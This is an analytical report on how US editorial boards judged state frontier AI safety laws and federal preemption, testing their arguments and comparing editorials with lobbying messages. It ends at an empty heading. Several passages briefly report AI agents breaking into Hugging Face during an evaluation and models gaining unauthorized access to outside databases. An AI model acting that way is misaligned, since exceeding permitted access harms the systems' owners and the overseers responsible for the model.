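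The draft was harder for editorial boards to judge than the moratorium had been. Because it included federal safeguards, the 2025 complaint that Washington was offering nothing in place of state laws no longer applied. A board would have to compare those safeguards with the state laws the draft would remove, and none is known to have done so in an editorial.

By early October, Senator Cantwell, who had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, had proposed a framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) gave the framework a mixed review. Londono argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it was a "unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork was "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This may have been criticism of Cantwell's framework or approval of part of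 it. Searches did not establish whether the framework would override state frontier laws, set a minimum that states could exceed, or leave the question open.

In mid-September, McDaniel reported for NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not move quickly. Two weeks later, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

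### Did the events of 2026 move any board?

No board is known to have changed its position during 2026. Detecting a change would require editorials by the same board from before and after an event, and searches found no such pair. The Denver and Bloomberg editorials both date from December 2025, and the Charleston City Paper has no known earlier editorial on the subject.

Boards had reason to reconsider. Bullock dated a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The shift was clearest among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Searches found no editorial connecting the break-in with state frontier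 laws or federal preemption.

The break-in could support either side of the preemption debate. It made catastrophic harm seem less speculative, which strengthens the case for state laws like SB 53. But an attack by one company's agents on another company's computers can easily cross state lines, and a board might decide that only the federal government could handle it.

Calls to slow AI development drew a quicker response. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies had to slow the improvement of their models, and leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Two days later, *Hey Dario* (2026), in the conservative online outlet the Washington Free Beacon, called him probably the most annoying chief executive in the country. The article gives the editors' own view, as an editorial would, but the Free Beacon is not a newspaper, and opposing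 a slowdown does not imply a position on state laws.

The Charleston City Paper published its editorial on September 17, five days after Amodei's announcement. It ran under the heading "Our View" and was credited to the editorial board. The board compared AI to "high-fructose corn syrup and Red Dye No. 3", two food ingredients that critics consider unhealthy. It seems concerned about products that companies sell widely before anyone has dealt with their risks, though the comparison does not make clear which risks of AI the board had in mind.

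The Charleston board's view of state laws could not be established. Its headline, that Congress "must step up", is compatible with at least three positions: that federal rules should replace state ones, that they should add to them, or that states should carry on until Congress acts. The editorial's date alone does not show that it was a response to Amodei, because Congress was already under pressure to act that week.

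The Vindicator in Youngstown, Ohio, published *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026) the same month. The newspaper's website files it under editorials, but newspapers sometimes put columns and guest articles there too, and searches did not confirm that it is the paper's own view. If the authorship were clearer, the article would be useful for a second Ohio-to-Carolina comparison.

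The article opens with regulatory capture, in which a company that cannot get rid of a law gains control of the officials who enforce it. Its first example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former federal airline regulator, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. The risk of capture is a reason to be wary when AI companies ask for federal regulation. It might also be a reason to keep state laws, since a company that captured one federal agency would still have to deal with the states, although companies lobby states too. The opening does not show whether the writer favored state laws, a better-designed federal agency or no regulation.

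In signed articles after the elections, writers at policy groups saw a new chance for a federal law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, observed that members of the new Congress wanted strict AI regulation but Trump could veto it, and hoped the two sides would settle on something milder. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argued on December 2 that Congress, not the states, should control a technology central to national security and foreign relations.

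On the same day, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over whether federal law should override state rules.

Searches found no newspaper editorial from the month after the elections. Searches for The Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal by name found nothing by either board on the order or the 2026 bills. The other large papers in the table could have changed their positions, or taken one for the first time, in editorials that these searches missed.

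## Which arguments did the boards accept, and do they hold up?

Most objections to frontier laws are weaker against the laws that passed than against SB 1047. Even SB 1047 exempted nearly all startups. One company can obey California's, New York's and Illinois's laws at once. Events in 2026 weakened the claim that catastrophic harm is hypothetical but did not refute it. As supporters of state laws predicted, Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, but that does not make any particular state law a good one. The boards' most widely shared view was that national rules would be best, but they disagreed about what states should do in the meantime.

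### Is catastrophic harm too hypothetical?

The Economist reportedly rejected SB 1047 for this reason, and the Southern California News Group reportedly preferred laws that address actual problems. The Los Angeles Times and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette instead accepted researchers' warnings.

A skeptic can accept that catastrophe is possible. Lawmakers who have never seen a harm can only guess at what would prevent it, and they have no good way to check whether their law works. If they guess badly, companies may follow useless rules for years. The victim of an AI-driven scam, by contrast, can tell legislators what happened and what would have helped.

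Ziosi (2026) accepted part of this argument in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53. Acting too early could lock in policies that don't work, Ziosi wrote, while acting too late could leave people exposed to serious risks. But according to the report, hypothetical risks became "serious, documented concerns" in the year after SB 53 passed. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

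This is good evidence about hacking, but the laws address much larger harms. SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone or done damage on that scale. It makes a catastrophic cyberattack more plausible but provides almost no evidence about biological weapons.

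The break-in also suggests that laws aimed only at catastrophes can miss some of the warning signs, a weakness that no known editorial has discussed. The incidents that developers must report under SB 53 mostly involve death, injury or catastrophe. Dangerous deception by a model also counts, but not if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, so the company could argue that it doesn't have to report such an incident.

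The claim that present harms should come first is unconvincing because a state can address both present harms and frontier safety, as the Los Angeles Times board rightly argued. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only a handful of the thousands of state AI bills it tracks concern frontier safety each session. So few bills are unlikely to have kept legislators from dealing with deepfakes or discrimination.

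The Economist's reported objection was therefore more persuasive in 2024 than it would be now. A board making it in late 2026 would need to explain why models that can already break into computers won't become capable of catastrophic damage, or why publishing safety plans wouldn't help.

### Should developers answer for what users do?

No board is known to have adopted this argument against a frontier bill. The Los Angeles Times reported it and left it unanswered.

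The argument has some merit, because the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee every use of it, and the threat of punishment works best on the person who chooses to do harm. A developer that might have to pay for other people's crimes has a reason to restrict access for everyone, including the many users who would do no harm. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. Howell thought developers could not manage the risks alone and that nobody should expect them to. Her argument supports sharing responsibility, which leaves room for some duties on developers.

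People disagreed about how much SB 1047 would have required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, examined four claims by the bill's opponents, two of which were about responsibility for harm.

One argument was that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called that virtually impossible, and Brookings agreed. But the bill at the time required "reasonable assurance", and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for hundreds of years. Brookings thought the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety and more predictable in court.

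Another claim, promoted by the startup investor Y Combinator, was that developers could be jailed "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". It was based on an earlier draft that made them submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California requires willfully stating something one knows is false. A wrong prediction about a model would not have qualified, but legislators removed the penalty anyway.

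Brookings also argued that SB 1047 mostly clarified an existing duty, because developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs. If so, anyone who opposed the bill on this ground should have objected to tort law too. But the bill would also have let the attorney general enforce the duty, and a company may reasonably fear a state lawsuit more than a theoretical private one.

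The objection was strongest for open models. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who warned of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". His warning fits the May 16, 2024, version of the bill better than the final one. Brookings acknowledged that under the May version, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. Under the final bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model became responsible for the result.

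That still left the original developer responsible for cheap alterations. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might have decided that this made it careless to release a dangerous model for anyone to download. Developers therefore had some reason to worry, though supporters of the bill could call such a verdict the right result.

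The later laws largely avoid this problem. They fine large developers for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework, or for making misleading statements about risk. Illinois also fines them for skipping the audit. None of the laws fines a developer because a user committed a crime. The amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm. Victims can still sue under existing law, as they could before.

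### Would regulation drive out startups, open models or the industry?

The Denver Gazette accepted the argument about industry but applied it to Colorado's discrimination law. No board is known to have accepted it as a reason to oppose a frontier law.

Brookings said that potentially the most widespread misstatement about SB 1047 was that it applied directly to small businesses, startups and academics. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that it covered fine-tuning regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost, which Brookings attributed to a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer.

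The bill's cost thresholds, $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, excluded nearly all such developers. The original bill set a threshold only for computing power. Legislators added the cost test because computing gets cheaper, and a small company might later have crossed the original threshold on an ordinary budget.

Brookings checked only opponents' claims, so its article doesn't show whether supporters were more accurate. It also doesn't settle whether the bill would have hurt startups indirectly, by making the larger companies' models they build on more expensive or less open. That argument is stronger than the one about coders and entrepreneurs, but it depends on how much large developers would have changed their behavior, which is unknown because the bill was vetoed.

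SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 give smaller companies more protection. All three define a frontier developer by how much computing power it used, so a startup that adapts another company's model probably doesn't qualify. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations but has revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. The million-dollar fines apply only to companies above that revenue.

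The California Legislature acknowledged a drawback of this leniency in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) described why the line is hard to draw, since too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models. A board that worries about startups will want a narrower definition, while one that worries about catastrophe will want a broader one.

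Li also argued that the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 would kill open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies it no longer controls. Brookings found this the hardest of the four claims to judge. After a June amendment, the requirement covered modified versions only if they were "controlled by a developer", but another phrase still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators added the limit there too in the final amendments, before the vote, which resolved a real ambiguity Li had pointed to. None of the three later laws has a shutdown requirement. Under them, releasing a model for download counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report but doesn't need permission.

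The fear that companies would leave is harder to reconcile with how the laws work. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A developer that moved from Manhattan to Texas would have the same duties as long as it served New Yorkers. To avoid those duties, it would have to give up its customers in the state, which is a much bigger sacrifice than moving an office.

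Opponents of state laws also complain that California and New York end up regulating the whole country. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made this argument to Congress. It conflicts with the warning that companies will leave, because companies gain little by leaving a state if its law applies to them everywhere.

The Carnegie report noted "striking advances" in AI, in subjects from mathematics to coding, during the year after SB 53 passed. The law evidently did not stop progress, but it is unknown whether companies would have invested more in California without it.

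### Would China gain?

The Denver Gazette accepted this argument too, again while discussing Colorado. The most serious version is that the United States and China are so close that small delays matter, and that American companies spend time on paperwork their Chinese rivals avoid. Thierer told Congress that regulating heavily would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" early in the race. He cited more than 1,000 pending AI bills, including about 50 in California and over 130 in New York.

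Hardly any of those bills concern frontier safety, and the frontier laws that passed mostly require developers to produce documents. Legislators in California and New York found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, these laws should cause little delay, because a company has to do little more than keep its existing promises and report on them.

Disclosure could also help China by revealing how American models work. The laws address this risk by letting developers remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Large developers must also describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, from theft. Stealing a finished model would help a rival far more than having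 a competitor spend a few weeks writing a safety plan.

The laws also apply to foreign companies, though they have no force inside China. A Chinese developer above the thresholds would have to file the same reports with New York if it offered its model there, but the state might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

The argument was stronger against SB 1047, which could have blocked the release of a model. That might have delayed the model by months, giving a rival time to catch up. To make the same argument against the laws that have been enacted, the Gazette needed to estimate how much delay they would cause, but it didn't.

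### What must one developer do under the three laws?

Bloomberg complained of 50 statehouses regulating AI, and the Denver Gazette wrote of a "crazy quilt". Both complaints were about AI law in general rather than frontier models specifically.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it nationwide in February 2028, when all the duties in the three laws are in effect.

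| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Describes the approach to ten topics | Describes "in detail" the handling of the same ten | Describes the approach to the same ten | Nearly coincide; New York's version should satisfy all three |
| Publish a report on the new model | Required | Required | Required; risk summaries must be machine-readable | Nearly coincide |
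| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Coincide if the company reports quarterly |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Required | Required | Required | Coincide |
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Differ; a report within 72 hours satisfies all three |
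| Report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Coincide |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Required, with monthly updates | None | Required, with monthly updates | Coincide in two states |
| File details of ownership and pay fees | None | Every two years | Every year | Differ |
| Hire an independent auditor | None | None | Every year | Illinois only |

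The Illinois entries are based on the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the final bill matches that version on the audits, deadlines and ownership filings. California's SB 53 already requires the same anonymous internal channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to officers and directors, so the firm was wrong to present the Illinois channel as going beyond California's rules.

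These duties don't conflict, because a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest version of each. If it learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday, New York and Illinois require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California's deadline is the Tuesday two weeks later, so Thursday's report meets it too. All three states let the company amend the report afterward.

Complying with all three still costs more than complying with one. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White called New York's 72-hour deadline part of a "marked departure" from California's law. That is fair, because lawyers may have to describe an incident before engineers understand it. The company also has to deal with agencies in three states. If it reported an incident to none of them, its maximum fines for a first violation would total $3 million, or 0.15 percent of its annual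 revenue.

The two laws could still diverge, because New York's new office can require additional reports or publications by regulation, without another vote in the Legislature. Gluck (2026) warned in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the remaining differences might affect companies trying to comply with both.

So far, though, the states have mostly copied one another. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thought the three laws looked like "an intentionally coordinated set". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI is a free-market think tank, so its support for mandatory transparency is a sign of how far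 the laws had moved from SB 1047.

The patchwork argument is therefore weak for frontier developers. When an editorial board cites hundreds of AI bills as a reason for Congress to preempt SB 53, it is using other companies' problems to justify relief for frontier developers.

Thierer's objection still holds after this comparison. He worried less about 50 different sets of rules than about one or two large states imposing theirs on everyone. Closer agreement between California and New York strengthens that objection. People in Texas can't vote for the California legislators whose rules shape the models they use, and they don't gain a say when other states copy those rules.

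### Should Congress set one standard?

The Los Angeles Times, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the Denver Gazette all accepted some version of this argument. It is plausible because companies offer the same model in every state, a cyberattack can cross the country in seconds, and the federal government has intelligence agencies that no state can match. Londono of the Cato Institute added that experience with other digital technologies had already shown how costly differing state rules can be.

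Whether a single standard would protect the public depends on what is in it. The moratorium offered nothing in place of state laws, but the draft Great American AI Act has rules on frontier models that closely track those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI noted that the draft would also set up regular audits by independent organizations and authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would run the system.

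Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the draft's three-year limit and a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The limit is a sensible way to address the worry that Congress will freeze rules for a technology that keeps changing, but it does not address Bullock's objection that the draft would remove too many other state laws.

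OpenAI proposed a similar exchange that month. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the company wanted Congress to write recent state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states. The public would lose little on frontier safety if Congress copied the laws faithfully, and the obvious test of that would be whether it kept Illinois's audits.

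States differ in how far they would defer to a federal standard. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its whole act if that standard required independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. A board that wants one standard could ask Congress to pass one that meets these conditions. That standard would remove much of the duplication without preemption.

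The boards agreed that a federal law would be better than a state law, but disagreed about whether a state law would be better than no law in the meantime. The first preference doesn't settle the second question. The Los Angeles Times board ranked a federal standard first, SB 1047 second and no rules last. The Denver Gazette also put a federal framework first, but preferred no rules to Colorado's law. Each board's conclusion follows from its ranking.

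The Financial Times's and Bloomberg's full rankings are unknown. Counting all four papers as supporters of preemption assumes the answer to the question that divided them.

### If Congress does not act, should states?

The Los Angeles Times accepted this argument in 2024. The Seattle Times used a similar argument to oppose the moratorium, as did The Daily World in an article that may be an editorial.

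The prediction behind this argument has held up. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted two failed attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws by April 2026, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. Although Congress was deadlocked, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on June 1.

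The most direct challenge is constitutional. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress's failure to act does not give states the authority to pass sweeping AI laws. They would have Congress regulate the national AI market and let states police harmful uses within their borders. In their view, many state bills, including some in California and New York, imposed costs on the rest of the country that far outweighed the local benefits.

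Perault and Ramaswamy are right that Congress cannot give states power by doing nothing, but states already have the power to protect their residents and don't lose it when Congress fails to act. It is harder to judge whether a law's burden on other states is excessive. Perault and Ramaswamy published their article on September 2, 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul replaced most of the RAISE Act. The burden they described is smaller now, and the three laws impose largely the same one. They also wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and had fought SB 1047, so their estimate of the burden needs checking against someone else's.

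The argument from inaction can justify having some state law, but not a badly written one. Colorado's discrimination law also filled a gap, and the governor later regretted signing it.

The Los Angeles Times also predicted that a California law could push the federal government to set standards, and this has partly come true. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", the Future of Privacy Forum reported. New York and Illinois followed it, and now the federal draft does too. But the board had endorsed SB 1047, which included a release ban and audits. SB 53, the law that shaped the federal debate, has neither, and many of SB 1047's critics could accept it.

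### Does waiting repeat the mistake made with social media?

The Los Angeles Times is the only board known to have used the comparison with social media to support a frontier bill. Legislators let social media companies grow for years before trying to limit the harm. By then the companies had enormous numbers of users, money for lobbying and businesses built around the practices lawmakers wanted to change. AI companies are growing at least as fast, so rules that are hard to pass now may be much harder to pass later.

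The comparison fails in one important respect because social media's harms built up gradually, and lawmakers who acted late could still reduce them. They could not do the same after a biological attack, so waiting could be a far worse mistake with AI. But people could observe what social media was doing to its users. In 2024 lawmakers had much less evidence about how an AI catastrophe would happen, and they could learn something by waiting a year. The history of social media shows that delay does harm, but it is much less useful for choosing between a release ban and a disclosure rule.

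SB 53 offers a way to act before the evidence is complete. Under its approach, which the Carnegie report describes as "trust but verify," companies choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. This information is meant to improve later laws. California must publish summaries of critical safety incidents starting January 1, 2027, New York a year later, and Illinois by the start of 2029. If companies report the incidents that matter, legislators who use these summaries will be better informed than those who voted on SB 1047.

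Newsom's veto is a small test of the board's warning. It delayed a frontier law in California by a year, and no known AI catastrophe occurred during that year. The law that California then passed, SB 53, was weaker, but two other states copied it and members of both parties in Congress drew on it. A defender of the veto can say this result was worth the wait. A supporter of SB 1047 can answer that the Hugging Face break-in happened while SB 53 was in force, and that the law may not even have required a report.

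## How closely did editorials follow the messages of companies and campaigners?

The Los Angeles Times board made many of the same arguments for SB 1047 as the bill's supporters, and its description of one provision closely matches a press release from Senator Wiener's office. But the board left out several of the supporters' favorite arguments, and it agreed with OpenAI that federal rules would be better than state ones. No evidence found so far directly shows that a company or campaign group shaped a newspaper's editorial on these laws. The clearest link between a campaign and a newspaper is a signed column by Steven Greenhut, whose employer had joined the lobbying against SB 1047.

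SB 1047 is the best bill for this comparison because both sides published their arguments and the Los Angeles Times editorial is available in full.

### The case against SB 1047

By mid-July 2024, Andreessen Horowitz had published an open letter against SB 1047. According to Fortune (2024), the firm warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses.

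On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. A later document from the House Science Committee Democrats lists Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who also represented parts of Silicon Valley, among the other signers. The signers argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI's risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024), so California would be requiring safety work before experts had agreed on how to do it. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, Government Technology reported. Nancy Pelosi, who did not sign the letter, separately called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

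OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21, the day before the Los Angeles Times published its editorial. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, supported the aim of making frontier models safe but did not want a state to pursue it. He argued that biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them. He said that if states competed for the few people who understood these risks, the expertise would be spread too thin. He also preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws" and predicted that engineers would leave California. In his view, states could still make rules on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

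Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, since Kwon objected to letting the attorney general and a state board oversee such risks, but not to the testing and safety duties. Wiener also dismissed the threat that companies would leave California as a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians.

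Trade groups joined in over the next nine days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom on August 22 that the bill was "premature" and could deter small businesses from using open models. On August 27, eight organizations sent the letter published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They included R Street, which employed Greenhut, and the technology trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. The groups objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical". On August 30, the trade associations SIIA and CTA warned in *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security.

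These opponents disagreed about whether the danger justified regulation. The coalition treated catastrophic harm as entirely theoretical, which would give federal agencies no more reason than California to prevent it. OpenAI accepted that the danger was serious enough to regulate but argued that the federal government should do it. Newspapers that opposed or criticized the bill could follow either argument. The Economist's reported description of the danger as "quasi-religious" is closer to the coalition's position, while the Financial Times's preference for federal rules is closer to OpenAI's.

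The opponents also quoted one another. Kwon cited Lofgren and the other House members, the U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and Khanna, and the coalition borrowed the House members' argument that developers cannot completely control their users. An article quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten traced part of the House members' case to an op-ed by Fei-Fei Li. According to the article, neither the op-ed nor the politicians who cited it mentioned that Li had founded an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. A newspaper that treated each letter as a separate expert judgment would therefore have overestimated how many people had independently examined the bill.

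### The case for SB 1047

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, he promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" and said the duties would not apply to startups with less powerful models. By late August, he was repeatedly calling the bill "light-touch". In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published when the Legislature passed the bill, he also said it would write into law promises the largest companies had already made.

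Three advocacy groups formally backed the bill as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their messages differed. The Center for AI Safety's representatives talked about preventing critical harm while allowing innovation. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action wanted to "hold Big Tech accountable" and let the public decide how important technology was used. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered the House members directly, writing in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state.

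The sponsors helped shape the bill as well as promote it. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Wiener said he wrote it with input from the Center for AI Safety. According to Astral Codex Ten, CalCompute, the proposed public computing service, was Economic Security California Action's idea. So if an editorial resembles one of Wiener's press releases, the words or ideas may originally have come from a campaign group.

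Prominent AI researchers also called the bill light-touch in the letter to Newsom that the Los Angeles Times board quoted. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers who supported the bill, answered Li in a Fortune op-ed, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step" (Bengio, 2024).

Both sides also used opinion polls. Astral Codex Ten, whose account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, accused opponents of releasing a poll with loaded wording. Supporters then worked with opponents on a fairer question, and Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent. The agreed wording makes this the better poll, although most respondents had probably not studied what the bill required.

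### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's position matched neither campaign's. The company first argued that SB 1047 would create complex legal obligations and hold back innovation. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that it objected in particular to letting the attorney general sue a developer for negligence when no disaster had occurred.

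After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits likely outweighed the costs, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting. The company thought the bill would make developers more open about safety and push them to invest in reducing risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that California needed some framework that roughly did these things, whether or not it was SB 1047.

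Astral Codex Ten described Anthropic as coming out in support of the bill, which is slightly stronger than what Anthropic wrote. The AI industry had no single message to compare editorials with. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, so an editorial board could agree with an AI company whether it supported or opposed the bill.

### How to compare an editorial with a campaign

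A simple method is to list an editorial's arguments and distinctive phrases, then look for each one in statements that companies and campaigners published before the editorial. It also matters whether the board named its source and whether it agreed. What the board rejected, left out or added should count as much as the matches, because a search for matches alone is likely to find some in any editorial.

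An argument shared by an editorial and a company or campaigner is weak evidence of influence, because two people who follow California politics may independently decide that Congress is too slow. A shared unusual phrase is stronger evidence. A shared mistake is stronger still, because two writers are unlikely to make the same one independently.

Even a close match between an editorial and a campaign's message does not show that the campaign changed the board's mind. The board and the campaign may have relied on the same facts, the same experts or the same beliefs about government. A board that had already decided to endorse a bill might take a description from a press release to save time. Conversely, a board persuaded by a lobbyist in a private meeting might explain its position entirely in its own words.

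### The Los Angeles Times editorial

The Los Angeles Times board published its endorsement on August 22, a week after the House members' letter and Bengio's op-ed. The table compares the editorial's main points with the messages from each side.

| Point in the editorial | Nearest earlier message | How the board used it |
|---|---|---|
| The bill is "an important first step" | Bengio's "measured first step", August 15 | As its own view |
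| CalCompute would be "a public cloud computing cluster" | The same words in Wiener's February release | As a plain description |
| The bill is "remarkably light-touch" | The researchers' letter to Newsom | Quoted, with the source named |
| National rules would avoid "a patchwork of state policies" | OpenAI's "patchwork of state laws", August 21 | Accepted, but as no reason to oppose the bill |
| Lawmakers should concentrate on present harms | The House members' letter, August 15 | Quoted and rejected |
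| Developers would answer for what users do | Several opponents | Reported, with no direct reply |
| Technology executives welcome regulation, then fight it | None in the letters and releases above | Apparently the board's own addition |

The closest match concerns CalCompute. In February, Wiener's office had described it as a computing cluster that would let "startups, researchers, and community groups" take part in developing large AI systems. The board wrote that it would help "startups, researchers and academics" develop AI models. The sentences share a structure and much of their wording, though both writers could have taken the phrase about a computing cluster from the bill or a summary of it.

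Both descriptions also overstated what the final bill would do. The bill would only have set up a group to plan CalCompute, and the trade groups complained on August 27 that legislators had reduced it to "a mere feasibility study". If that change came before the editorial, the board repeated an outdated description, probably from Wiener's office or from someone who had relied on it. A week later, Wiener's office was still promising that the bill would establish the cluster, so its press releases would not have alerted the board to the change. But CalCompute was a minor part of the bill, so the match is little evidence of why the board endorsed the bill.

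The match with Bengio is much weaker. People call many bills a first step, and the board's sentence shares only that phrase with his. The board could also have drawn on the guest article that the Los Angeles Times ran two weeks earlier.

A third similarity is that the board and Senator Scott Wiener both cited net neutrality and data privacy as subjects on which California had already led the country. Wiener did so after the veto, in a statement from his office that called Newsom's decision a missed opportunity to lead again. The editorial appeared more than five weeks before that statement, so the board could not have been repeating it. Wiener may have borrowed the comparison from the board, but more likely both chose California's most obvious examples.

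Opponents complained of a "patchwork" of state laws, and the board accepted that complaint. It probably did not get the word from OpenAI, whose letter was only a day old. Supporters of state laws have used the word too. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it also preferred federal rules to a patchwork, but argued that AI would not wait for Washington. The Los Angeles Times had made almost the same argument the year before, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which side a writer is on.

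The board left out several messages that would have helped its case. It did not mention the polls, or that large companies had already promised to do some of what the bill required. It quoted researchers who judged the bill to be "light-touch", but did not describe it that way itself. These omissions are hard to explain if the board was simply working through the campaign's list of arguments.

The board's account of the opposition was less complete. It reported that the House members thought the bill "premature", but left out their reason, which was that the science of testing models was still undeveloped. This objection was more serious than the complaint about hypothetical risks, because it meant developers might be unable to do what the bill required even if the danger was real. The board also omitted OpenAI's argument about federal expertise, possibly because it had finished writing before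 the letter appeared.

The board avoided the opponents' worst mistakes. It repeated none of the four misleading claims that Brookings later examined.

The board agreed with supporters that government should act and with OpenAI about which level of government was best. It was probably familiar with both campaigns. The CalCompute sentence is reasonable evidence that the supporters' material reached the board, directly or through other writers, but not that it persuaded the board.

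### An opposing column

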